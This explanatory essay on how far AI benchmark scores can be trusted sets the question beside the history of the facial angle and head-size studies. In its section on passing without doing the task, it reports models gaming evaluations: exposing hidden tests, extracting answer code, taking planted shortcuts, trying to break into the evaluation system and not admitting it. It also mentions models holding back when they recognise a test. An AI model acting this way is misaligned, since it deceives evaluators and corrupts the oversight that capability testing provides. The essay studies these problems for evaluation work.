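A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train a model for the test. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the problems but puts only 80 per cent of its solutions in the format that the marking program accepts. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. If practice with the format raises the 80 per cent to 98, the score rises to 58.8 per cent, although the model can't solve any more problems than before. The new score is arguably more accurate, but it gives the model an unfair advantage of almost 11 points over a model that never had the practice.

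Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for models to produce. They recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell a badly formatted answer from a wrong one.

Practice can also teach a model more than a test's format. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the research group METR's well-known graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In 2025 the leading models were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. One more success raises the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. A company that trained its models on those topics, perhaps because customers also cared about them, could have raised its models' results on the graph without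 intending to. The post offers no evidence that any company did.

A good check is to hold back entire kinds of task, since practice with one kind also raises scores on new questions of that kind. The harness written with three ARC-AGI-3 games in mind helped Opus 4.6 enormously on one game and not at all on another. It would have looked like a general advance to anyone who tested only the first.

### Clues in the wording

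Test writers can give an answer away by accident. In the MNLI benchmark, a model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and they often used a negative word such as "not" when they needed a contradiction. A model that has learned this pattern can often choose the right label without using the first sentence.

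To find out how much such shortcuts matter, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the questions. Earlier work had found that people often can't answer what remains. RoBERTa, a small older model trained for the task, scored 87.8 per cent on the intact questions, where guessing would score 33.3. Without the nouns, it kept 72 per cent of its margin above guessing, so it still answered about 73 per cent correctly.

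The systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72 per cent of their margin on MNLI. They kept 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a similar benchmark that has fewer clues because its writers tried to fool strong models.

MNLI is old and widely copied, so contamination might explain the difference instead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this in two ways. First, they searched the public training data for a family of open models called OLMo and found the first passage for 72 per cent of the items in ANLI's first round, but for only 21 per cent of MNLI's. If memorisation explained the difference, MNLI's share should have been higher. Then they built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Language models wrote the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known clues, and 14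 volunteers checked the labels.

All eight large language models kept more of their margin on the MNLI-style items than on the clue-free ones. When the researchers removed the small grammatical words that carry the clues but left the nouns and verbs, the advantage reversed. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 168 items in one style and 148 in the other, but the reversal is hard to explain by anything except the clues.

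Deleting words isn't a complete check. Models also did well on damaged questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark without such clues, because they could answer many of them from general biomedical knowledge. And Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38 and 43 per cent). Models that reason may rely less on shortcuts, though Grok attempted only 400 items from each benchmark.

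### Errors in the answer key

If a benchmark's stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six physics benchmarks on which the best models seemed to struggle. The physicists sorted the apparent failures into real mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader, and faults in the question or its stored answer. In the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they reviewed 152 cases and attributed four to the model.

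Some of the grading errors were elementary. One problem asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, but the grading program compared how the two were written and gave the answer a zero.

The main result is that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on HLE-Physics, the physics questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. But the review kept only 116 of the 202 questions. If a model always scored zero on the 86 that were dropped, dropping them would by itself raise its score from 47.3 to 82.3 per cent, so the result depends heavily on whether the experts were right to drop them. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, is more convincing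 because the experts dropped only one question, repaired 29 and kept the same grading procedure. The score there rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

For four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so they could find right answers marked wrong but had little chance of finding wrong answers marked right. Auditing passes as well as failures can find both kinds of error.

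Errors in programming benchmarks can make scores too low or too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

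The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be good work on badly specified tasks, but a score above 70 per cent, the share of sound tasks, is a reason to check those passes.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that a model that can run code has many more ways to find a solution the evaluator never intended. It may be able to read the hidden tests, alter the scoring program or look up the answer.

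In June 2026 METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that a model attempts more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. On some tasks GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated these attempts.

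| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of these treatments is fully satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

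Evaluators can look for weaknesses in a test before any model takes it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to attack a benchmark's scoring. It found 219 separate flaws and, on most of the ten popular benchmarks they tried, got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On four of the benchmarks, repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly all to under 10 per cent.

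BenchJack's agents were looking for flaws, so the result doesn't measure how often models exploit them in an ordinary test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. The researchers judged that 57.1 per cent of the runs exploited the shortcuts, and prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 points. The tasks were artificial and the shortcuts deliberate, so the rate elsewhere may be quite different, but an evaluator who leaves such a shortcut open should expect models to take it.

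After the test, someone has to read what the model did. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and has also used a language model to flag suspicious actions. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because models did not consistently admit it. They often left it out of their written reasoning too.

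AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was accidentally impossible, and the model tried to break into the evaluation system from an outside server. Evaluators could include impossible tasks deliberately, since any pass on one must come from something other than the ability they are testing.

### Scores that are too low

A model can also score below its ability because the evaluator prompted it badly or withheld something it needed. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. It is easy to miss because a low score looks much the same whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

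Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that, after they deleted the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 per cent of the MNLI pairs. Judged by those labels, it had kept only 22 per cent of its margin above guessing. But the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer still distinguished the pairs. When the researchers subtracted the model's constant preference for one label, the figure rose to 49 per cent, so more than half of its remaining ability had not shown in its answers.

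Missing tools have a similar effect. A model that could check a long calculation by running a few lines of code may fail if it has to write out every step. Safety filters can also hide an ability, since a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task scores the same as one that can't do it. In one set of cyber tests, AISI therefore switched off the developers' filters and gave the models internet access, which a human attacker would have. Those results are the right ones for finding out what the model can do, though they don't describe the product the public uses.

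Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed under different conditions. It may even have recognised the test and held back. Anyone claiming that a model lacks an ability should therefore test it with several prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, and report how hard they tried.

Evaluators should choose the prompt using practice tasks and save the real test tasks for the final measurement. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true success rate of 70 per cent, and an evaluator tries each one on the same 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 78 or 79 per cent on average through luck alone, and should fall back to about 70 per cent on new tasks.

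### Goodhart's law

Developers choose between versions of a model in much the same way, keeping whichever scores best. Quanta Magazine calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word", because they measure the field and govern it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down when governments used them to steer policy.

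A model's score reflects both its ability and irrelevant influences. As long as nobody is trying to raise the score, ability may account for most of the differences between models. Once a higher score brings customers or investment, people have a reason to increase it in whichever way is easiest, whether or not ability improves.

The facial angle is an extreme case because it doesn't measure any ability that could improve. A dentist could raise a patient's angle from 70 degrees to about 73 by moving the front teeth back five millimetres, and a Greek sculptor could carve a head with an angle of 100 degrees.

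An AI score can rise in either way. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three trained versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all the test questions averaged 53.3 per cent, and the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 per cent.

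The extra clean examples probably taught the model something general, since nobody deliberately put the test questions in them. The copied questions took far fewer resources and produced more than half as large a gain. On the Minerva Math benchmark, the model trained on the test questions scored 44.5 and the one trained with 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5, so a customer who saw only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

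Preparing for a test improves the ability it is meant to measure when getting better is the easiest way to score higher. A typist who doesn't know which passage the test will use has to get faster at typing in general, instead of practising one passage. The same is true of models if the questions are new each time and too varied to prepare for individually, and if the grader is hard to fool. A test made up of the actual work is safer still, because even narrow practice then produces something the user wants.

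Goodhart's law is a tendency, and sometimes ability improves along with the score. GSM8K has been a target for years, and its questions have circulated more widely than any others that Cheng and colleagues tested, yet the sixteen models did just as well on fresh versions. Whether through learning, exposure to the questions or both, the models can now do that kind of school mathematics. On AIME 2024, their scores fell by 14 points when the problems changed, but they still solved 70 per cent of the new ones.

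## Comparing the score with other measures

An evaluator can run a controlled test for an irrelevant influence only after suspecting it, but comparing the score with other measures can expose influences nobody had thought of. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If two benchmarks both test mathematical reasoning, the models that do well on one should do well on the other. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if scores on a maths benchmark agree with scores on history trivia as closely as with those on another maths benchmark, nobody has shown that models have a distinct mathematical ability, even if they solve the problems.

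The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two checks in 1959. In their design, researchers measure several constructs, each by several methods, and correlate every result with every other. Measures of the same construct should agree even when the methods differ, and a shared method alone should not make measures of different constructs agree.

### Blumenbach compares the angle with the skull

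Nobody in 1795 had a second measure of intellect to compare with the facial angle, but Blumenbach, who criticised Camper that year, could compare the angle with the rest of the skull. His collection was larger and more varied than Camper's. Sommer reports that he found very different skulls may share an angle and similar skulls may differ in it. Camper's shifting reference points may explain some of this disagreement, but Blumenbach also thought that an anatomist could learn little from a profile alone.

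The facial angle is measured in profile, so anyone using it to estimate brain size was ignoring the breadth of the skull. Two braincases can have the same outline from the side and the same facial angle, even if one is 13 centimetres wide and the other 15. If they are otherwise the same shape, the wider one holds about 15 per cent more.

Blumenbach proposed looking from above and behind instead. He removed the lower jaws, stood the skulls in a row on their cheekbones, and compared them all at once. His plate of the skulls of a Georgian woman, a woman from Guinea and an Evenki man shows obvious differences in breadth. The method produced no number, so observers who disagreed could not easily settle the matter. Blumenbach thought the Georgian skull the most beautiful and took it to be closest to the original human form, but he did not use the method to rank minds. According to Sommer, he had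 already argued in a 1787 essay that Africans were not inferior to the rest of humanity. Theories of Race's *Johann Friedrich Blumenbach* quotes the 1799 English translation, which refers specifically to their mental faculties.

His comparison shows that the angle has poor convergent validity as a summary of skull shape. The angle also fails the discriminant check as a measure of intellect, because it closely tracks how far the jaws project and changes as a child's teeth come through, and nobody believed that either of these was intellect.

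### More measures of the same head

In *Researches into the Physical History of Man* (1813), James Cowles Prichard saw no sense in comparing peoples by one measurement, especially when a single individual stood for each people. This was a little unfair to Camper, who had also compared cheekbones, eye sockets and the length of the head behind the ear, but it was a good objection to the people who had kept only his angle. Prichard added that no feature of the skull was shared by all members of one people and found only among them, since head shapes that anatomists considered typical of Africans or Asians also occurred among Europeans.

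Prichard studied how peoples were related, and he relied mainly on comparing their languages, then their religions, political institutions and customs. These kinds of evidence can mislead in different ways. For example, a people may adopt a neighbour's language without adopting its religion. If several kinds of evidence point to the same relationship, their agreement supports it more strongly than agreement between two measurements of the same bone would.

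In 1800 Cuvier compared the area of the skull with the area of the face as an alternative to Camper's angle, intending the ratio to express the balance between mental and sensory powers. His ratio ranked Europeans, Asians and Africans in the same order as the angle had, but this is not independent confirmation, because a larger jaw can lower both numbers. Suppose a head has a braincase area of 160 square centimetres and a face area of 40, a ratio of 4. If a bigger jaw adds 10 square centimetres to the face, the ratio falls to 3.2 with no change in the brain, and if the jaw also comes forward, the angle falls too. Readers could see which area had changed if an anatomist published the two separately, but not from the ratio alone.

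In the 1840s the Swedish anatomist Anders Retzius introduced another measure, the width of the skull divided by its length. It would have separated the two imaginary braincases above, whose ratios were 72 and 83 per cent. Yet according to *Codifying a Diagrammatics*, the anatomist Georges Pouchet was still complaining in 1858 that anthropology had no definitive method. Anatomists could not learn which skull measurements, if any, were connected with the mind just by adding more of them.

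### What a correlation implies

Psychologists use the latent factor model to work out what agreement between tests might mean. In its simplest form it says that

score = loading × ability + error.

The ability is "latent" because nobody observes it directly. If the score and the ability both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between them. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as confusing wording or luck.

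Suppose one benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and another has a loading of 0.7. If their errors are unrelated, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. This correlation is only moderate, even though both benchmarks measure the same ability fairly well, so an evaluator should not expect two good benchmarks to agree perfectly.

With a third benchmark, researchers can work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. If the three loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A researcher who knows only the correlations can calculate the first loading as √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42), which is 0.8. Factor analysis does the same kind of calculation with many tests and, if necessary, several abilities.

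We cannot tell from the calculation what the factor is. Two multiple-choice benchmarks that test unrelated abilities will also correlate at about 0.56 if both have a loading of 0.75 on skill at multiple-choice questions. That shared skill would produce the correlation, just as the jaw produced the correlation between Cuvier's ratio and the facial angle.

### Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks

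Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's design to AI. They gave 53 models up to 1,000 questions from each of 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. The capability groups were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. Reasoning included school maths problems and logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, and knowledge included medical exam questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed.

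They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. The other four ranked models partly by whether they answered in the expected format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

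The remaining capability benchmarks converged well, but reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with each other. Excluding summarisation, the average correlation within capability groups equalled the average between groups to two decimal places. The result was nearly the same for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

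Rankings can hide differences between benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, using either one ability score for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured how often the predictions ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Separate scores improved this figure by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. On average, reasoning benchmarks were therefore slightly easier to tell apart from each other than from knowledge benchmarks.

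A developer can't cite a higher score on one of these reasoning benchmarks as evidence that a model's reasoning, rather than its knowledge, has improved. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things in a language model, because the benchmark labels are broad. The reasoning group includes a test of whether two database records describe the same item, and many exam questions in the knowledge group also require some reasoning.

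The study also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a scoring format (multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, or free text judged by another language model). Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a construct, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers only distinguished benchmarks judged by a model from all the others, sharing a construct no longer predicted agreement. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because only the refusal benchmarks in these three groups used a model as judge, so the regression was mostly comparing refusal with everything else.

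*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The researchers' software estimated how strong each model was on a few underlying abilities, how hard each question was, and how well each question separated strong models from weak ones. It had no information about what any benchmark was meant to measure. The researchers found two main dimensions, which Ai2 called general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time they repeated the analysis.

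| Benchmark | Kind of task | Correlation with general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.97 |
| BBH | Assorted puzzles | 0.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.81 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.72 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.67 |

These correlations are partly a result of the method, because the researchers estimated the general reasoning dimension from answers to the same benchmarks, but the lower ones are still informative. If general reasoning were the only thing connecting the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH would correlate at 0.97 × 0.94, or 0.91, but MATH and MuSR at only 0.70 × 0.67, or 0.47. General reasoning accounts for about half of the variation in MATH scores (0.70², or 0.49), so someone choosing a model for mathematics should also look at its MATH score.

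Ai2 also tested the model of abilities on answers it had held back. The software's predictions of whether an AI model would get a question right were correct 79 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The comparison is a fair test of the software but is weak evidence about the number of abilities, because the simpler method also had no information about which questions were hard.

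Both studies found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate with reasoning scores. Their agreement is limited, though, because Ai2 included only six capability benchmarks, all for general reasoning. Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

### Is there a general factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lay behind people's results on different mental tests. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in AI scores. Kearns reviews three such studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ruan and colleagues (2024), and Ilić and Gignac (2024), and then analyses 19 kinds of puzzle from BBH.

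| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | not given | about 80% of all variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 65.6% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variation |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because "shared variation" excludes variation specific to a single test. But in each study, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Ilić and Gignac planned to group the tests by human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They got an acceptable fit with a factor that affected every test, which they named "Artificial General Ability". Burnell and colleagues, who studied far fewer models, preferred three factors.

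Sceptics reply that models can improve at many separate things at once. Among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Similarly, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more and better data, and later models benefit from techniques that earlier developers lacked. Scores on unrelated tasks would then rise together even if no single ability connected them.

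Kearns argues for a version of this, in which the dominant factor is a stand-in for the size of the model. Size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values in the network), accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in the factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The rest of the evidence for this version is mixed. When Kearns added size to the factor model and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. But the curve without size gave almost the same result (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve caused the split. Kearns's model also predicted scores on new puzzles with a smaller average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but a difference that large could easily be luck (*p* =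 0.637).

A broader version of the argument fits Kearns's numbers better. Suppose the 19 puzzles require 19 unrelated skills, and each skill improves with the total resources behind a model, including its data, its training methods and the advantage of a late release. If every puzzle has a loading of 0.8 on resources, any two will correlate at 0.64, which is the average Kearns found. Suppose also that the number of parameters accounts for only half of the variation in resources. Removing its effect leaves each score with a variance of 0.68 and each pair with a covariance of 0.32, so the correlation falls to 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, close to the 0.48 Kearns found.

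This close match is also consistent with a general ability. Replacing "resources" with "general ability" in the calculation, with the same loadings and the same relation to size, leaves every number the same. Correlations between finished models therefore can't settle the dispute.

An experiment might show whether AI models have a general ability or only separate skills. Researchers could take several copies of one model, train each further in a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. If extra training in mathematics also raised the scores for law and programming, that would support a general ability. If it raised only the mathematics score, the skills would look separate. A single result would not be enough, since some skills may overlap even if others don't.

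In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that a factor drawn from a population of models depends on which models are in it, and that this population changes quickly. It may also contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

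Romero and colleagues would rather tie AI scores to human performance. They rate the demands of each question on 18 scales, and set each scale's levels by how many people in the world could answer such a question. On a scale with a base of ten, a tenth as many people succeed at each step up. This gives a fixed point of comparison, but nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers instead had a language model extrapolate from school tests and other existing results, and those estimates need checking too.

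A general score can be useful even if no single ability produces it. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which sums five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and breathing. The total can help a midwife even if the signs don't correlate. An average over many benchmarks can likewise summarise how much a model can do. The average becomes misleading when someone treats it as the cause of the scores and expects it to predict performance on a task unlike any of the benchmarks.

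### Telling species apart and telling people apart

The facial angle roughly sorts monkeys, apes and people in the order most observers would rank their intellects. Cuvier and Geoffroy took this as a reason to use the angle to compare people with one another. But a measure can work across widely different cases and fail among similar ones.

The first is that small real differences get lost in the error. Suppose a score correlates with an ability at 0.9 across a very mixed group, and we then look only at members whose abilities are close together. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the narrower spread of ability as a fraction of the wider one, the new correlation is

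*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the score's correlation with another measure (*r*) is 0.9 across all models, and the standard deviation of scores in a narrower group is one fifth as large (*u* = 0.2), the correlation within that group drops to 0.38. The score still measures the same ability, but it separates the models in that group less clearly, and a longer or more careful test would help.

Second, the score may have no connection with the ability within the narrower group. A monkey and a person differ greatly in both jaw and brain, so a measure of either will separate them. Two people may differ only in the jaw, in which case measuring the angle more exactly only describes the jaw more exactly. The facial angles of Jacquart's medical colleagues differed by as much as twenty degrees, though presumably all of them had completed their training.

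Blumenbach made a similar point using domestic pigs, some of which have solid hoofs like a horse's. He accepted that Africans were closer to apes than other people were only in the sense that these pigs are closer to horses than other pigs are. He added that almost every major division of humanity included a nation, such as the Sami or the Inuit, whose faces careful observers had compared to those of apes. These remarks come from an 1865 English translation by a supporter of slavery, who had no reason to make Blumenbach sound more egalitarian than he was.

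Benchmarks are often good at separating generations of AI models. ARC-AGI-3 easily separated GPT-6 Astra from the best models of six months earlier. But with adapted software, Astra and its successor both score at or near 100 per cent, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish them. Two of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues discarded had the same problem. In one, models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in the other, they judge whether a film review is positive. Both were once useful tests, but on each the gap between the best model and the median one had shrunk to less than 5 per cent of the scale.

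A benchmark can also fail to separate the leading models reliably even when their scores are well below the maximum. Suppose true scores across several generations of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the test has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its reliability is 400/409, or 0.98. If this year's leading models have true scores with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the reliability of the same test among them is 4/13, or 0.31, and more than two thirds of the variation in their scores is noise. The evaluator could reduce this noise by adding questions, but the remaining differences might still come from the answer format, the software around the model or the topics a developer chose to train on.

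None of the three new studies can show how much this affects the leading models of late 2026. The leaderboard that Kearns used closed in March 2025, and Ai2's models all date from that month or earlier. Desai and colleagues included some later models, but their sample ranges from half a billion parameters to 685 billion. Even the newer half includes both very small and very large models, so strong correlations within it could still come mostly from differences in size.

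Kearns's prediction test comes closest to an answer. For each puzzle, Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to fit the relationship between abilities and scores, then used it to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average error rose by about a third, from 0.860 to 1.156. The error fell on 13 of the 19 puzzles but rose sharply on a few, and was ten times as large on "Web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth. So the relationship found in the weaker models usually held for the stronger ones, but sometimes failed badly.

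Correlating benchmarks across only this year's leading models is unreliable because there are too few of them. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, so it is compatible with either no agreement or very close agreement. An evaluator will usually learn more by comparing two models at a time on several benchmarks that test the same skill but were made by different people and are scored in different ways. If one model wins on all of them by more than sampling error would explain, it is probably better at that skill. If the winner changes from one benchmark to the next, a customer should find out which benchmark most resembles the intended work before paying more for either model.

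## Testing the score against results outside the test

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still share a fault, so an evaluator also has to compare the score with something other than a test. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an independently recorded result that matters outside the test. Psychologists call that result the criterion. For example, an employer can compare applicants' typing scores with the number of pages they type in their first year, and a regulator can compare a model's safety scores with its later accidents.

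The main risk is that the outside result isn't independent of the test score. A supervisor who has seen the typing scores might, in good faith, give the best scorers the easiest manuscripts. The scores would then seem to predict output even if they measured nothing.

### The criterion of 1795

Cuvier and Geoffroy offered a criterion, the achievements of whole peoples, but nobody had recorded those achievements independently. They claimed that no people with low foreheads and projecting jaws had equalled Europeans. This claim relied on the opinions of Europeans who already judged minds by the shape of heads, so it was not independent evidence that head shape indicates intelligence.

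Checking a score against expert opinion can be misleading, because the opinion may be influenced by the same irrelevant trait that the score measures. Suppose that ability is unrelated to the shape of the face, and that a naturalist's opinion of people's intellect correlates at 0.6 with their ability and at 0.5 with the shape of their faces. The facial angle could then correlate at 0.5 with the naturalist's opinion and at zero with ability. Measuring more faces would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not expose the error.

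As they worded the claim, one counterexample would have refuted it, and Gall later thought he knew several. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as equalling Europeans, so a believer could dismiss any example.

Cuvier and Geoffroy did not compare individual people's facial angles with their intellect. Jacquart, who measured his medical colleagues' angles in 1856, could have made this comparison using their examination results.

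### Pearson's students and schoolboys

About half a century later, the English statistician Karl Pearson and his colleagues made a comparison of this kind, using the length, breadth and height of the head instead of the facial angle. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) compared the head measurements of 1,011 Cambridge graduates with whether each had earned an honours degree or only a pass. The examiners had marked papers without measuring heads, so the type of degree was an independent criterion. Its correlation was 0.086 with head length and 0.045 with head breadth.

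Critics had suggested that head size should be judged in proportion to the body. When Lee and colleagues divided head length by height, the correlation fell to 0.071. They also had measurements of 2,005 schoolboys, adjusted to the age of twelve, and ratings of each boy's intelligence. Of the boys whose heads were taller than 127 millimetres from the ear upwards, 45 per cent were in the "intelligent" group, compared with 44 per cent of the other boys.

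One critic objected that the school measurements must have been worthless. Lee and colleagues had a good answer. Brothers resembled each other closely in both head size and rated intelligence, and if careless measuring or rating had hidden a connection between heads and minds, it should have hidden that resemblance too. The ratings did correlate with other things, such as being good at games. That correlation was 0.21, far higher than the one with head height, though teachers may simply have thought better of athletic boys.

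Pearson's larger paper of 1906, which he later summarised in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, reached much the same conclusion. Among more than a thousand Cambridge students, the correlation with intelligence was 0.111 for head length and 0.097 for head breadth. Results for twelve-year-old boys and girls were similar. These correlations are too large to be luck in a sample of that size, but Pearson called them "absolutely idle for any individual prognosis". With a correlation of 0.11, if we pick two students at random and guess that the one with the longer head is more intelligent, we will be right about 53.5 per cent of the time. Cambridge students differ less in ability than the general population, which tends to lower a correlation, but this can't explain the equally weak results for schoolchildren.

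Francis Galton found the result hard to believe when Pearson wrote to him in December 1901 that the correlation was "practically negligible". In a reply printed in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he wrote that it puzzled him more as he recalled the eminent men he had known. He remembered the great dome of the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester, the very large head of William Gladstone, and the skulls of a deputation of physicists he had once sat behind. But he had picked his cases by eminence and remembered the striking ones, and he had not counted eminent men with small heads or obscure men with large ones. Still, he added that he could say nothing against the validity of Pearson's results. Both men were committed eugenicists, so neither had reason to welcome evidence that the shape or size of a person's head reveals little about their mind.

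Pearson also warned against mixing different kinds of people. Cambridge undergraduates had larger heads than convicted criminals, but he thought it would be "wholly misleading" to infer from this that ability goes with head size. The two groups also differed in upbringing, food and social class. Berry and Büchner quoted this warning in *The Correlation of Size of Head and Intelligence* in 1912, but still compared 355 prisoners in Melbourne with anatomists, university teachers and medical students. They found that the prisoners had the smallest estimated brains and concluded that intelligence and head size were connected. They had no intelligence scores for anyone and could not obtain the prisoners' heights.

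### Binet turns to tasks

The French psychologist Alfred Binet, famous for his later intelligence test, began by measuring heads. In 1901 he published four studies of schoolchildren in and around Paris, with 59, 100, 26 and 60 pupils. Stern's review of the studies, *Literaturbericht*, reports that the average difference in head measurements between the brightest and the least bright pupils was usually about one millimetre. The less intelligent pupils varied more, and they had most of the very large heads as well as most of the very small ones, so an unusually large head was not a sign of intelligence.

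In 1905, Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a different kind of test. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) calls the use of physical signs an indirect method because it "conjectures the mental from the physical". The new scale set children tasks of increasing difficulty. The first was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and another was to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. These tasks sampled mental performance, whereas head length was only a sign of it. Binet and Simon tried the tasks on children in a Paris hospital and in primary schools, and discarded many that did not work. Binet compared psychologists who invented tests without trying them on children to a man who explores Algeria on a map in his dressing gown.

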